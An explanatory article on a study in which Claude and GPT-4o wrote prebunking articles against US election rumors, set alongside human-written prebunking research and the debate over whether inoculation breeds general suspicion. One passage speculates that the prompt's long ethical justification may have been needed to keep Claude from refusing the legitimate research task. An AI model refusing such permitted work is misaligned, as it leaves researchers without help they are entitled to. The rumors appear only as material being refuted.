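# AI-written prebunking against election misinformation: the Washington University and Caltech study

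## What did the researchers report, and what is prebunking?

US voters who read a short article written by a language model (an AI system that generates text, such as Claude or GPT) were less inclined to believe a false claim about elections that they read just afterwards. Their belief in the claim was about half a point lower on a 0-to-10 scale than that of voters who had first read an unrelated article. When the researchers asked again a week or more later, the gap had shrunk to about a sixth of a point.

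Prebunking is psychologists' term for warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they encounter it in full. People had written prebunking texts for years, and what was new here was using AI to write them. Most of the half-point difference arose because voters in the comparison group believed the claim more after reading an article that promoted it, while voters who had first read a prebunking article stayed roughly where they had been. On average, the prebunking articles kept a misleading text from persuading voters but did little to lower their existing belief in the claim.

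Four researchers wrote the study. Mitchell Linegar, the lead author, worked on it as a doctoral student at Caltech and is now a postdoctoral scholar at Washington University in St. Louis. R. Michael Alvarez is a professor of political and computational social science at Caltech and co-directs the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project. Betsy Sinclair chairs the political science department at Washington University. Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, has long experience with prebunking. The John Randolph Haynes and Dora Haynes Foundation funded the work through a grant to Caltech.

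The polling company YouGov surveyed participants on 7–14 August 2024, about three months before the presidential election, and surveyed the same people again on 21–26 August. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) reported the results that October in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, a preprint, which is a paper that researchers make public before a journal accepts it. The journal *Royal Society Open Science* published the final version in August 2026. Caltech announced it on 27 August in *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026). Washington University followed on 14 October, more than two years after the experiment and less than three weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, with *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026). By then, Padmanabhan (2026), in *Voters Confront Flood of AI Misinformation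 Ahead of Nov. 3 Midterms*, had described voters who were encountering many AI-generated falsehoods while relying more and more on AI to explain their choices.

The researchers' claims became more modest by the time the study appeared in the journal. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) wrote in the subtitle of *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, a set of conference slides from February of that year, that such interventions "increase confidence in American elections". According to the journal abstract, which appears in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, the articles "modestly offset declines" in confidence. The preprint as revised in 2025 also offered a defense against false narratives "across all domains", while the journal version limits the finding to elections and leaves public health and climate to future work. The later wording fits the data better,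 because every rumor in the experiment was about elections and confidence in the national count fell in both groups, though it fell less among voters who had read a prebunking article.

Caltech misstated one result in its publicity. It said that the system softened the fall in election confidence and that this effect "was still measurable a week later". In the preprint's figures, the effect on belief in the rumor lasted, but the effect on confidence in the national count was no longer statistically significant at the follow-up.

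### The five election rumors

An election rumor is a false or unsupported claim about how officials ran an election. Linegar and colleagues chose five common ones, most of them going back to the 2020 presidential contest, and assigned each participant one at random:

- **Voter fraud:** people voted illegally, for instance as noncitizens or under someone else's name, in numbers large enough to change the outcome.
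- **Voter rolls:** registration lists are so inaccurate, or so easy to manipulate, that officials may have counted votes from ineligible people.
- **Hacking:** someone broke into voting machines or counting systems and changed the results without detection.
- **Blue shift:** a lead that changes hands after election night, as officials count later batches of ballots, is a sign of cheating.
- **Voting machines:** certain methods or equipment, such as mail-in voting, drop boxes or particular machines, are inherently insecure or served as tools of fraud.

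The blue shift takes its name from the color of the Democratic Party. In some places, mail-in ballots lean Democratic and in-person votes lean Republican. If officials there count the mail-in ballots later, a Republican lead can shrink or vanish overnight without anyone doing anything wrong.

Several of these rumors start from something true. The team promoted them with articles from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that contain a good deal of accurate material. Antrim County in Michigan at first credited thousands of Republican votes to Democrats in 2020, then corrected the figures. A federal judge criticized the security of Georgia's new voting system. Neither fact supports the rumors' conclusion that someone stole an election. Refuting such a rumor requires conceding the error or weakness and then explaining why the conclusion does not follow, which takes more work than a flat denial.

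Before the experiment began, about 44% of participants rated their belief in their assigned rumor above 5 out of 10, including roughly three quarters of Republicans and a fifth of Democrats. Yet there is little systematic evidence of significant fraud in contemporary American elections, as the same team points out in a later paper, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026). They describe a loop in which belief in fraud lowers confidence in the institutions that run elections, and low confidence may make people readier to accept the next story about fraud.

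False claims about the 2020 result motivated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which the preprint gives as its main example of what election rumors can do. Larry Norden, who runs the elections program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials have increasingly faced threats of violence because of misinformation. In the Caltech announcement, Sinclair describes officials also having to answer call after call and email after email about the latest rumor.

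### How inoculation is supposed to work

Prebunking is based on inoculation theory, which compares resisting misinformation to resisting disease. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened pathogen so that the body can fight off the real one later. The theory holds that showing people a weakened version of a false claim, along with a refutation, can similarly help them resist the claim when they encounter it later.

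The experiment's article on voter rolls illustrates the steps. It opens with a forewarning that politically motivated people often spread false information about elections and that readers may come across some. It then gives the weakened dose, an invented news item claiming that a state has more than 10,000 registered voters aged 150 or over, some with birth dates going back to the Civil War, and that officials are hiding this. The item is deliberately exaggerated so that readers would recognize the type of story without finding this example convincing.

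The refutation follows immediately. Many registration systems fill in a placeholder such as 1 January 1900 when a voter's birth date is missing, so an impossible age usually means the date is missing. In a state with 5 million registered voters, 2,000 questionable entries are 0.04% of the total. Election offices also regularly remove dead voters and duplicates from the lists.

Participants then read what the team calls the full-exposure article, a persuasive piece promoting the rumor. For the voter-roll rumor, this was a Breitbart report that nearly 2,400 people on New Jersey's lists were 105 or older. A reader who already knew about placeholder dates could use them to explain those ages, while a reader of the placebo article, an AI-written piece about remote work and city planning, had to come up with an explanation unaided.

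*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, a review of the theory, sets out the standard account of why prebunking includes a warning as well as a refutation. In this account, the warning creates a sense of threat: people realize that a view they hold is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. The refutation gives them the material to do so. Researchers disagree about how much the threat contributes, and the voter experiment cannot settle the matter because every prebunking article contained both parts.

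The election study divides a prebunk into three parts, while some accounts divide the same content into two. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, lists a forewarning and a refutation, and includes the false claim in the warning ("people may try to manipulate you by saying X"). The statement also makes a more useful distinction between issue-based inoculation, which addresses a particular false claim, and technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to spot common tricks such as emotional manipulation. The articles in the election study are mainly issue-based, though each closes with general advice about sensational language and checking sources. They are also what the statement calls passive, because readers are given the counterargument and do not have to produce their own.

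The American psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s. He studied what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone attacks them. He suspected that this made them fragile, much as a person raised in a germ-free environment has no defenses against infection. He and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the idea in 1961. According to the passage from their paper in the University of Florida's *Inoculation and Prebunking*, strong counterarguments easily weakened the beliefs of people who were unprepared, but did substantially less damage if people had first seen weakened counterarguments. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues recount in *Sixty years later* that people who had seen weakened attacks on their position also held out better than people who had seen only arguments in its favor. McGuire's explanation was that people make little effort to absorb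 support for a truism because it seems to belabor the obvious.

Election rumors are very different from that setting, because confidence in the vote count is not a truism in the United States, and by August 2024 few voters were likely to be hearing about voter fraud for the first time. A participant who already rated the rumor at 9 out of 10 believed it before reading the prebunking article. Psychologists call inoculating people at that stage therapeutic inoculation, and Linegar and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can help. They regard it as especially relevant for Republicans, who were more likely to have heard the rumors already. The experiment therefore tested prebunking against a new article making an old claim. It did not test how well the method works against a rumor that nobody has heard before.

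### Why act before the claim arrives

Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have encountered it, as fact-checks do. People often continue to rely on a falsehood even after seeing it refuted, which psychologists call the continued influence of misinformation. Linegar and colleagues consider this a larger problem than backlash, an older worry that a correction could strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken, partly because it has to repeat the claim. More recent work has cast doubt on how often backlash happens.

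What people think before they hear a claim also affects how firmly they believe it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* notes that people who were suspicious of the US government's motives for invading Iraq in 2003 were less likely to keep believing false reports about the war after those reports were retracted. Prebunking is meant to create some of that suspicion about a particular claim.

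The order therefore matters a great deal. In the experiment, the prebunking article came first. Caltech reversed the order in its announcement, writing that participants read the article endorsing the rumor and that some "then received" the prebunking article, which would be debunking.

Prebunking has its own drawback, which is that writers must predict a rumor or spot it early enough to reach people before it does. They have to be ready to do this for many rumors, only a few of which will ever matter, while fact-checkers can wait and answer the ones that spread.

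### The cost of answering every rumor

Until recently, an expert had to write a new prebunking text for each new rumor. The writing is delicate because, as Linegar explained in the Caltech announcement, the text has to present the false claim clearly enough for readers to understand it, but not so persuasively that it does harm. Specialists can do this for a handful of claims, but they fall behind during an election campaign, when rumors appear daily and change as they spread.

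People who spread rumors don't have this difficulty. Sinclair said in the same announcement that fiction has become easier and cheaper to produce with AI, "while verified truthful information is still expensive to produce". She told Savat that her team asked whether the technology driving the problem could help solve it.

To limit the work required of experts, the researchers had people with experience of writing prebunks refine a set of instructions for the language model on just one rumor. The model then used those instructions and official information about election security to write articles on all five rumors. Linegar and colleagues compare this approach to mRNA vaccines, in which developers keep the same platform and swap in a new target. The team has also released a public demonstration that drafts prebunking articles from trusted facts, and hopes election officials will use the framework.

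This makes only the drafting cheap. Someone still has to notice each new rumor and get the article to voters before they encounter the rumor; the preprint lists both among the things a working system would need. The model also needs verified information as an input, which is the expensive item in Sinclair's comparison. In the experiment, that information came from "Rumor vs. Reality", a page that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, maintained on its website. The page is no longer available there, and the preprint refers readers to an archived copy.

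## How well does prebunking work when people write it?

In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) had already turned entries from "Rumor vs. Reality", the government page behind the AI-written articles, into short articles of their own for two experiments in the United States. They used material from Brazil's electoral court for another experiment in Brazil. Linegar and colleagues noted in their 2024 preprint that inoculation researchers had only recently begun to study election misinformation.

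### Explaining election security in the US and Brazil

YouGov surveyed 3,772 Americans for the first experiment, from mid-October 2022 until the day before the midterm elections. Carey and colleagues randomly assigned each person to read one of three sets of articles. The prebunking set began with a general article about false rumors. Four more articles each countered a rumor by describing a safeguard, such as certifying voting systems or maintaining registration lists. Those four each began by warning that politically motivated groups were trying to mislead voters. The placebo set covered subjects like cooking sauces and hiking.

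The remaining set tested a rival approach, corrections from credible sources who speak against their own interest. It described Republican judges, governors and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election. A Republican who distrusts fact-checkers may find it harder to dismiss a correction from Trump's own attorney general.

Prebunking and the Republican testimony both helped a little. In the placebo group, 71.8% said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 75.4% after prebunking and 76.1% after the testimony. Among Republicans, the figures were 32.5%, 38.5% and 43.8%, in the same order. Prebunking also raised confidence in the 2020 and 2022 vote counts, but it did not measurably change how many House seats people thought fraud would decide.

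For ethical reasons, the team did not show anyone an article promoting fraud claims. The differences are therefore changes in existing beliefs, which the AI-written articles did little to shift. Carey's participants got a much stronger treatment, though. They read five texts, answered a question about each, and had to reread any text whose question they got wrong. Most had also heard the fraud claims long before, so the treatment was partly debunking. Democratic Erosion's evidence brief *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation What Works* (2024) groups prebunking and debunking together as corrections because they are so hard to separate outside a survey.

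Carey and colleagues questioned the same people again in December and January. They could no longer detect most of the effects, although in December the prebunking group still believed there had been less fraud in 2020 than the placebo group believed. The later estimates were too imprecise to show how much the effects had faded.

The Brazilian experiment took place in February 2023, weeks after supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, the defeated president, stormed Congress. It had 2,949 participants. In the placebo group, 56.6% were confident in the 2022 election, compared with 63.4% of those who received prebunking and 64.2% of those who received statements mostly from Bolsonaro's allies, including one of his sons. Among the third of participants who felt most warmly toward Bolsonaro, prebunking raised the share who were confident from 20.0% to 28.2%.

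Prebunking did better than the allies' statements on most of the nine outcomes, which also covered beliefs about fraud and knowledge of election procedures. The comparison was somewhat uneven, partly because the team ran short of time and one of the four articles meant to quote Bolsonaro's allies quoted neutral observers instead. The allies were also speaking right after the election, whereas the American articles could draw on court cases that judges had already resolved.

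### The facts or the warning?

In January 2023, Carey and colleagues tested whether the facts worked without the warning, using the roughly 2,000 Americans still in their survey panel. Some read the prebunking articles with the warning, some without it, and the rest read the placebo.

The facts reduced false beliefs even without the warning. On average, 19.5% of the placebo group rated false statements about election procedures as accurate, compared with 12.3% of people who read the articles with the warning and 10.6% of those who read them without it. Among Republicans, the figure was 41.3% in the placebo group, 24.4% with the warning and 19.7% without it.

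The articles without the warning had a statistically significant effect on five of six broader measures of election confidence and perceived fraud, while the articles with it had no significant effect on any. Carey and colleagues concluded that new factual information produced the effects. That is reasonable, but the experiment gives much weaker evidence that warnings do harm. When the researchers compared the two versions directly, they found a significant difference on only one of the six measures. Confidence in the 2024 election was slightly higher with the warning (86.4%) than without it (85.5%), compared with 84.5% in the placebo group.

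There is better evidence that the warning made the articles less effective among Republicans, whose belief in false claims fell significantly less when it was included. Carey and colleagues suggest that it may have reminded them of fact-checkers, whom most Republicans regard as unfair. Every AI-written article opens with a similar warning. If the same pattern holds for those articles, the useful part is the explanation of, say, placeholder birth dates, and the warning could be removed without much loss.

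Gordon Pennycook, a Cornell psychologist who was not involved, reached the same conclusion about facts in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* (2025). Nathan Walter, who studies communication at Northwestern University, doubted that a single message would help much when people constantly see misinformation: "Eating one protein shake doesn't counter all the cheeseburgers you had."

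### Slow counts in Arizona

Voters can become suspicious of an election without hearing a rumor. Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues tested this with nearly 10,000 Americans in spring 2023 (*Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, 2024). First, a random half of the participants watched a 40-second video from Arizona's Secretary of State explaining why accurate counting takes time. Then half of all participants were told, truthfully, that news agencies had taken six days to call Arizona's 2022 election for governor. The other half read the same text without any mention of the delay.

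The table gives the percentage in each group who trusted Arizona's election results "some" or "a lot".

| | Not told of the delay | Told of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video | 69.1% | 64.1% |

Among people who had not seen the video, learning of the delay lowered trust by 6.5 points. Among people told of the delay, the video raised trust by 3.9 points, or about 60% of that loss. Lockhart and colleagues say in their abstract that the video "more than makes up for" the drop, but their table shows that people who saw the video and learned of the delay still trusted the results less than people who did neither. In the body of the paper, they correctly say that the video offsets most of the distrust.

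Republicans reacted most strongly to both the delay and the video explaining it. The delay lowered their trust by 9.6 points, compared with 3.6 among Democrats, and the video raised it by 7.5. Since the text about the delay did not mention fraud, participants must have become suspicious on their own. The blue shift rumor relies on the same suspicion, and an election office that expects a slow count can explain the reasons before anyone alleges fraud.

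### Refuting a claim or teaching the tricks

The American and Brazilian articles were issue-based, answering particular claims. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues describe the technique-based alternative, which uses short videos on five manipulation techniques, including false dilemmas and personal attacks. The examples, one of them from the cartoon *Family Guy*, are humorous, fictional and nonpolitical so that viewers don't feel their own side is under attack. Roozenbeek said in the University of Bristol's *Experiment on YouTube shows potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* that the videos "make no claims about what is true or a fact".

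This avoids two of the difficulties with prebunking particular rumors, because nobody has to predict the next rumor or assemble verified facts about it. But viewers learn nothing about elections. Someone who can spot scapegoating still doesn't know why a registered voter might appear to be 150 years old, and a calmly written rumor may use none of the tricks viewers have learned to spot. Some evidence also favors being specific. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a preprint that pools 56 samples, puts the average effect of these interventions at a small 0.16 standard deviations. It estimates that interventions that follow several recommended practices, such as checking the facts of a claim and tailoring the content to a specific belief, could exceed 0.3.

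The AI-written articles are mainly issue-based but end with a little general advice. Participants read that advice together with the refutation, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice added to the effect.

Technique videos have reached far more people than any of the articles. Google, its Jigsaw unit and the non-profit Moonshot made three for the European Parliament elections of June 2024, and their campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users. The videos covered scapegoating, discrediting opponents through personal attacks, and decontextualization, which means removing context that would change the meaning of information. About three months after the vote, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over (*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 2026).

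Participants watched one of the videos or, in the control group, highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. They then saw a series of posts, some manipulative and some neutral versions on the same subject. One manipulative post was "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!", and its neutral counterpart gave a figure for how common shopping addiction is. For each post, they rated how manipulative it was, picked the technique from a list and said whether they would share it.

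The 50-second videos slightly improved all three kinds of judgment. Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones | Effect of the 50-second videos (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Rating how manipulative a post is | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Naming the technique | 0.20 to 0.38 |
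| Deciding what to share | 0.07 to 0.18 |

The effect on ratings was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on a scale from −6 to 6. Sharing decisions improved mostly because people were more willing to share neutral posts. Only the decontextualization video made people less willing to share manipulative posts, and the scapegoating video made them slightly more willing. Biddlestone and colleagues did not measure whether the videos reduced belief in election rumors.

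When the researchers analyzed the countries separately, ratings improved in only five of the twelve. The videos may still have worked in the other seven, because even the largest national samples could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 or more, which is larger than the study's average effect on ratings.

After watching any of the videos, people more often wrongly labeled a neutral post with a manipulation technique instead of choosing "None of the above", though they did not rate neutral posts as more manipulative. Biddlestone and colleagues suspect that the design of the labeling task caused these errors, because the answer options included decoy techniques that the videos had never explained. They also say that some viewers may have become too alert and seen manipulation where there was none.

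### Better judgment or more suspicion?

The main scientific objection to prebunking is that people who have learned to look out for falsehoods may reject more of everything, including accurate news.

Psychologists distinguish discernment, the ability to tell true from false, from response bias, a general tendency to call things true or to call them false regardless of what they are. For example, a reader might see 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and label 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones as false. If the same reader labels 75 of the false headlines as false after training, we still need to know how many true headlines they label as false to tell whether the training improved their discernment.

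| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | Correct answers out of 200 | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.1 |
| After, if only suspicion grew | 75 | 35 | 140 | 1.1 |
| After, if discernment grew | 75 | 20 | 155 | 1.5 |

A researcher who counted only the false headlines would see the same success in the last two rows. The final column gives *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the two percentages after each is converted into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the reader before training, 60% lies 0.25 above the middle and 20% lies 0.84 below it, so *d′* is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. If a reader merely becomes more suspicious, both positions move up together and the gap stays about the same.

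Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied a more flexible version of this method to five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players how people produce misinformation. Where the true and false items were comparable, players got no better at telling them apart and just answered "false" more often. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this can do more damage than believing a falsehood, because someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may refuse a vaccine. Similarly, a voter might come to doubt the certified result as well as the fraud rumor.

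Most people also have little need to be more suspicious of news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments on how people judge headlines and found that participants could generally tell true from false but erred toward disbelief. They concluded that getting people to accept true news would help more than getting them to reject more false news.

Researchers who had developed the method replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025; journal issue February 2026), which reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discernment, and participants did not become more suspicious or more gullible overall. Van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, another leading proponent of prebunking, are co-authors.

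This is far more data than the critics had, but Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If the group's false headlines were unrealistically easy to recognize, for instance, all the experiments would share that flaw, and adding more would not remove it. Stafford moved toward thinking that inoculation works, but also gave weight to an independent 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues, in which participants became more suspicious but no better at telling true information from false.

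A competing meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, supports the critics. The preprint, which covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false but did not make them better at telling true information from false. Only about 2,700 of those people received inoculation by itself, so the wider sample provides less evidence about inoculation than its size suggests.

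Van der Linden is an author of both the meta-analysis that found no added suspicion and the EU study in which viewers mislabeled more neutral posts. He is also an author of the AI study, so the best-known defense of prebunking in general is not independent support for that study.

For articles that refute a particular claim, Carey and colleagues have more relevant evidence than either meta-analysis. In Brazil and in their second American experiment, prebunking made people more likely to accept true statements and less likely to accept false ones, which general suspicion cannot explain. However, the statements closely followed the articles, so participants may have learned those facts without getting better at judging news.

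The AI study's main measure, rumor belief, covers only a false claim, so it cannot show whether readers got better at telling true claims from false ones or just became more suspicious. The study's measure of confidence in national elections provides a little evidence against general suspicion. If the articles had made readers distrust everything about elections, their confidence should have fallen more than the placebo group's, but it fell less.

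### Do corrections backfire?

Backlash, where a correction strengthens the false belief, would be worse than suspicion. Much of this worry comes from a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who later worked on the Carey study. In one of their experiments, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction were more likely to believe the claim than conservatives who had not read the correction.

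Later, larger trials seldom reproduced such results. Biddlestone and colleagues reviewed that literature and attribute most of the early cases to small samples, unreliable questions and other design flaws. Unreliable questions produce noisy answers, and when the true effect is small, noise can easily make people appear to have moved the wrong way. The researchers offer the same explanation for some of their own unwelcome results, including the mislabeled posts.

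Republicans became more trusting of elections on average in both American studies, and by more than other voters on several measures, even though they were the group most expected to react against messages defending American elections. The forewarning in the Carey experiment put some Republicans off, but it only weakened the correction. Republicans who read it were still far less likely to believe the false claims than those who had read about sauces and hiking.

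## How does the AI write a prebunking article?

Carey and colleagues wrote their articles themselves, rumor by rumor. Linegar and colleagues instead put that effort into writing a prompt, the instructions a user gives a language model. In the Caltech announcement, Linegar called this a way to "front-load human effort and expertise".

The team developed the prompt using one rumor, voter fraud. They gave a first draft to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, along with the full-exposure article on voter fraud and a set of official facts about election security. Claude wrote a prebunking article, and people experienced in writing prebunks reviewed it. The team then edited the prompt and had Claude write the article again. They repeated this until the article needed no more changes.

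The team revised the prompt instead of editing the article directly because a better prompt could improve every later article too. Once the reviewers were satisfied, the team used the prompt for all five rumors, each time inserting a new description of the rumor and a new Breitbart article.

The reviewers judged the drafts by reading them. Linegar and colleagues don't describe testing the drafts on voters, so at this stage they knew only that experts approved of the articles. They tested whether the articles changed people's beliefs later, in the experiment.

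Claude wrote the placebo article too. The team gave it one of the prebunking articles and asked for a similar one about remote work and city planning. The result has much the same structure: an exaggerated claim that up to 70% of downtown office buildings are vacant, a list of corrections, and advice to be wary of sensational stories. So the comparison group also read some general advice about doubtful claims, but nothing about elections.

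### What is in the prompt

The prompt begins with a background file on the project, most of which explains why the team considers the method safe, beneficial and ethical. Linegar and colleagues don't say why they included so much justification, but Claude might have refused the task without this background. AI companies train models like Claude to refuse to produce misinformation, and the task calls for a made-up news story containing false claims about an election.

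The task description comes next. Claude receives a rumor and an article promoting it, and has to return an article with a forewarning, a weakened dose and a refutation. The team added seven guidelines:

- Keep the dose to two or three sentences and refute it immediately.
- Use general language in the dose, without specific names, places or exact numbers, so that the article applies more broadly.
- Make the dose emotional and exaggerated, to mimic real misinformation.
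- Write the refutation in clear, factual language, and put statistics in context by comparing any errors with the total number of votes.
- Address common tactics, such as complex-sounding analyses or grainy videos offered as evidence.
- Emphasize that voter fraud is rare and that elections have many safeguards.
- Encourage readers to think critically and check facts.

The team also gave Claude an example article and told it to match the style and organization. They call the example the "final edited version" in the prompt, so it was probably the finished article on voter fraud. Claude followed it closely. All five articles open with an identical two-sentence forewarning, and four introduce the refutation with "Here's what you need to know". For each new rumor, Claude mainly had to write a new dose and a new refutation.

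The team calls the other four articles purely AI-generated. Nobody revised them individually, but Claude wrote them by imitating a text that experts had approved.

The voter fraud article doesn't follow all the guidelines. Its dose is several paragraphs long and describes a real event, a private company's review of the 2020 ballots in Maricopa County, Arizona. It names the company and its chief executive and gives an exact number of supposedly suspicious ballots. The other four doses are invented and name no real people or places, though only the one on voter rolls keeps to three sentences.

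### What the official facts supplied

The official facts came from CISA's *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality* page, which Carey and colleagues had also used. In each entry, CISA stated the accurate position first, then the rumor, and then explained the facts, usually with a list of laws and official sources. The AI-written articles instead put the false claim before the facts.

An archived copy of the page from January 2025, five months after the experiment, contains useful material for all five rumors. CISA explained how officials find and remove outdated records from voter rolls, test voting machines, and protect drop boxes. On hacking, it pointed out that a weakness in election technology is not evidence that anyone has exploited it. On the blue shift, it explained that election-night results are unofficial and that states count different kinds of ballots in different orders.

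These facts are general because CISA did not intend the page to answer claims about particular places. But Claude also used some very local facts. In the article on voting machines, it wrote that Georgia had recounted all 5 million ballots by hand and found a difference of 0.1053%. Claude probably took that figure from its training data. Giving a model official facts doesn't ensure that it will use only those, so someone has to check whatever it adds.

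### One article, part by part

The article on voter rolls follows the prompt most closely. In the forewarning, Claude blames "politically motivated actors" for false claims about elections without naming a party, which is consistent with the commitment to nonpartisanship in the background file.

The weakened dose is the invented report of more than 10,000 voters aged 150 or over. Claude places them in "Midwest State", an awkward name that results from the guideline against naming real places. The report also includes the claim that millions of votes from dead or fictitious people have swung recent elections, but 10,000 strange records could not account for millions of votes.

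Claude then makes three points in the refutation. The first is that impossible ages usually come from placeholder birth dates. This matches an entry on the CISA page, although CISA wrote that officials use placeholders "in rare instances" and Claude wrote that "many" systems do.

The second point is that 2,000 unusual records are 0.04% of a list of 5 million voters, which Claude considers far too few to significantly affect an election. The 10,000 voters in the dose would be 0.2% of that list.

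This is the weakest part of the refutation, because small percentages can decide close elections. Biden won Arizona in 2020 by about 10,500 votes, or 0.3% of the ballots. It matters more whether anyone cast a ballot using the odd records, and a missing birth date is no sign that anyone did. Claude left out the material CISA had supplied on this, which explained that voting in a dead person's name is illegal, that officials check signatures and other personal details, and that death records make it possible to trace such ballots.

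The third point is that officials regularly clean up the lists while taking care not to remove eligible people. CISA gave more detail about why outdated records remain. In most states, federal law bars officials from removing some voters in the 90 days before a federal election, and removing someone who may have moved can take more than two years. These details would have helped a skeptical reader understand why an honest election office might still have thousands of outdated records.

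The article ends with questions that readers can ask about similar stories, such as whether a number appears alongside the total number of registered voters. Claude also warns readers about emotional phrases such as "massive fraud" and "deliberate cover-up".

### Making a false claim clear but unconvincing

The weakened dose was particularly hard to design because it has to be clear without being persuasive. Linegar told Caltech that the team needed many rounds of revision before the model weakened the claims instead of copying their wording. Copying was an obvious risk because Claude's source for each rumor was an article full of persuasive arguments for it.

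The finished prompt still reflects this difficulty. The team asks for a dose that is clearly exaggerated or false, but also praises the example for its "convincing weakened dose".

Claude exaggerated the claims until few readers were likely to believe them, then immediately said they were false or misleading. It also introduced each claim as something readers "might come across", so that they would not take it for the article's own view.

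The experiment could not show whether the dose did any harm by itself, because participants read it together with the refutation and then read the Breitbart article before answering any more questions about their beliefs.

One drawback of exaggerating the dose is that a real rumor may sound much more reasonable. The Breitbart article on New Jersey's voter rolls attributes precise figures to a named foundation and contains neither of the emotional phrases that Claude warned about. Readers who relied on tone would have had little reason to doubt it. Remembering the explanation of placeholder dates would have helped them more.

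### How well did the articles match what participants read next?

Linegar and colleagues write in the preprint that their method worked for rumors "previously unseen by the AI", but this is true only in the sense that they had not adjusted the prompt for the other four rumors. For each one, they gave Claude the same Breitbart article that participants would read after the prebunk. Claude's training data almost certainly included these rumors too, since most had been in the news since 2020.

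Claude could therefore prepare readers for the specific arguments they were about to see, but it did this much better for some rumors than for others.

| Rumor | Story in the weakened dose | Article that participants read next |
|---|---|---|
| Voter fraud | A company finds 74,243 suspicious mail-in ballots in an Arizona county | Witnesses at an Arizona hearing allege large numbers of illegal votes |
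| Voter rolls | A state lists more than 10,000 voters aged 150 or over | New Jersey lists nearly 2,400 voters aged 105 or over |
| Hacking | A whistleblower sees foreign hackers change thousands of votes | Researchers and a judge warn that new voting machines are vulnerable |
| Blue shift | More than 500,000 votes for one candidate appear at 3 a.m. | A legal analyst says that reports of 120,000 votes in a row for Biden are not credible |
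| Voting machines | Software secretly switches millions of votes | Software wrongly gives Biden thousands of votes in Michigan |

The prebunk matched the Breitbart article very closely on voter rolls. Besides the implausibly old voters, the article reports 8,239 duplicate registrations and more than 33,500 records with placeholder or fictitious birth dates. Readers of the prebunk had just learned about both placeholders and duplicates. Claude's calculation of 2,000 odd records was also close to New Jersey's figure of nearly 2,400. But Breitbart also claims that almost 580 noncitizens were improperly registered in Illinois, and Claude had written nothing about noncitizens.

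Claude's text about hacking was a poor match for the Breitbart article, which is about machines that print a voter's choices as both text and a barcode. Voters can check the text, but the scanner counts the barcode, so a hacker might change the barcode without the voter noticing. Claude did not mention barcodes. It wrote about a whistleblower, grainy video clips and meaningless diagrams, none of which appear in the article. The grainy videos probably came from the guideline about common tactics.

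Claude also missed the best available reply to that article, CISA's distinction between a weakness and evidence that someone has used it. Claude did mention that audits after an election would reveal large-scale manipulation, which is relevant because Breitbart quotes a report saying that only such an audit could detect altered barcodes.

During a real campaign, voters would see many versions of a rumor, and the model would not have been given most of them. The guideline on general wording should help with that, but the experiment did not test whether it does. A stricter test would have the model write a prebunk from one article and then show participants a different article promoting the same rumor.

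The need for an input article also affects how early the method can be used, because someone must already have written a piece promoting the rumor, or the user must write one. The prompt includes a short description of the rumor too, but the experiment does not show how good the articles would be if the model had only that description and the official facts.

For their second experiment, in the fall of 2024, Linegar and colleagues used the same prompt to have OpenAI's GPT-4o write articles on voter fraud and voter rolls. The method therefore doesn't depend on Claude, although the team again supplied articles endorsing the rumors.

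### The public demonstration

Anyone can try a version of the method on the team's ElectionBot website. The site is older than the journal article, and Linegar and colleagues invited people to try a chatbot there in their slides from February 2025. The site now also has a tool that writes prebunking articles. According to the journal abstract published by WashU, the tool drafts an article from trusted facts the user supplies.

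An election office could, for example, enter its own rules for updating voter lists. That would make the article more specific than one based on CISA's page, which covers practices common to many states.

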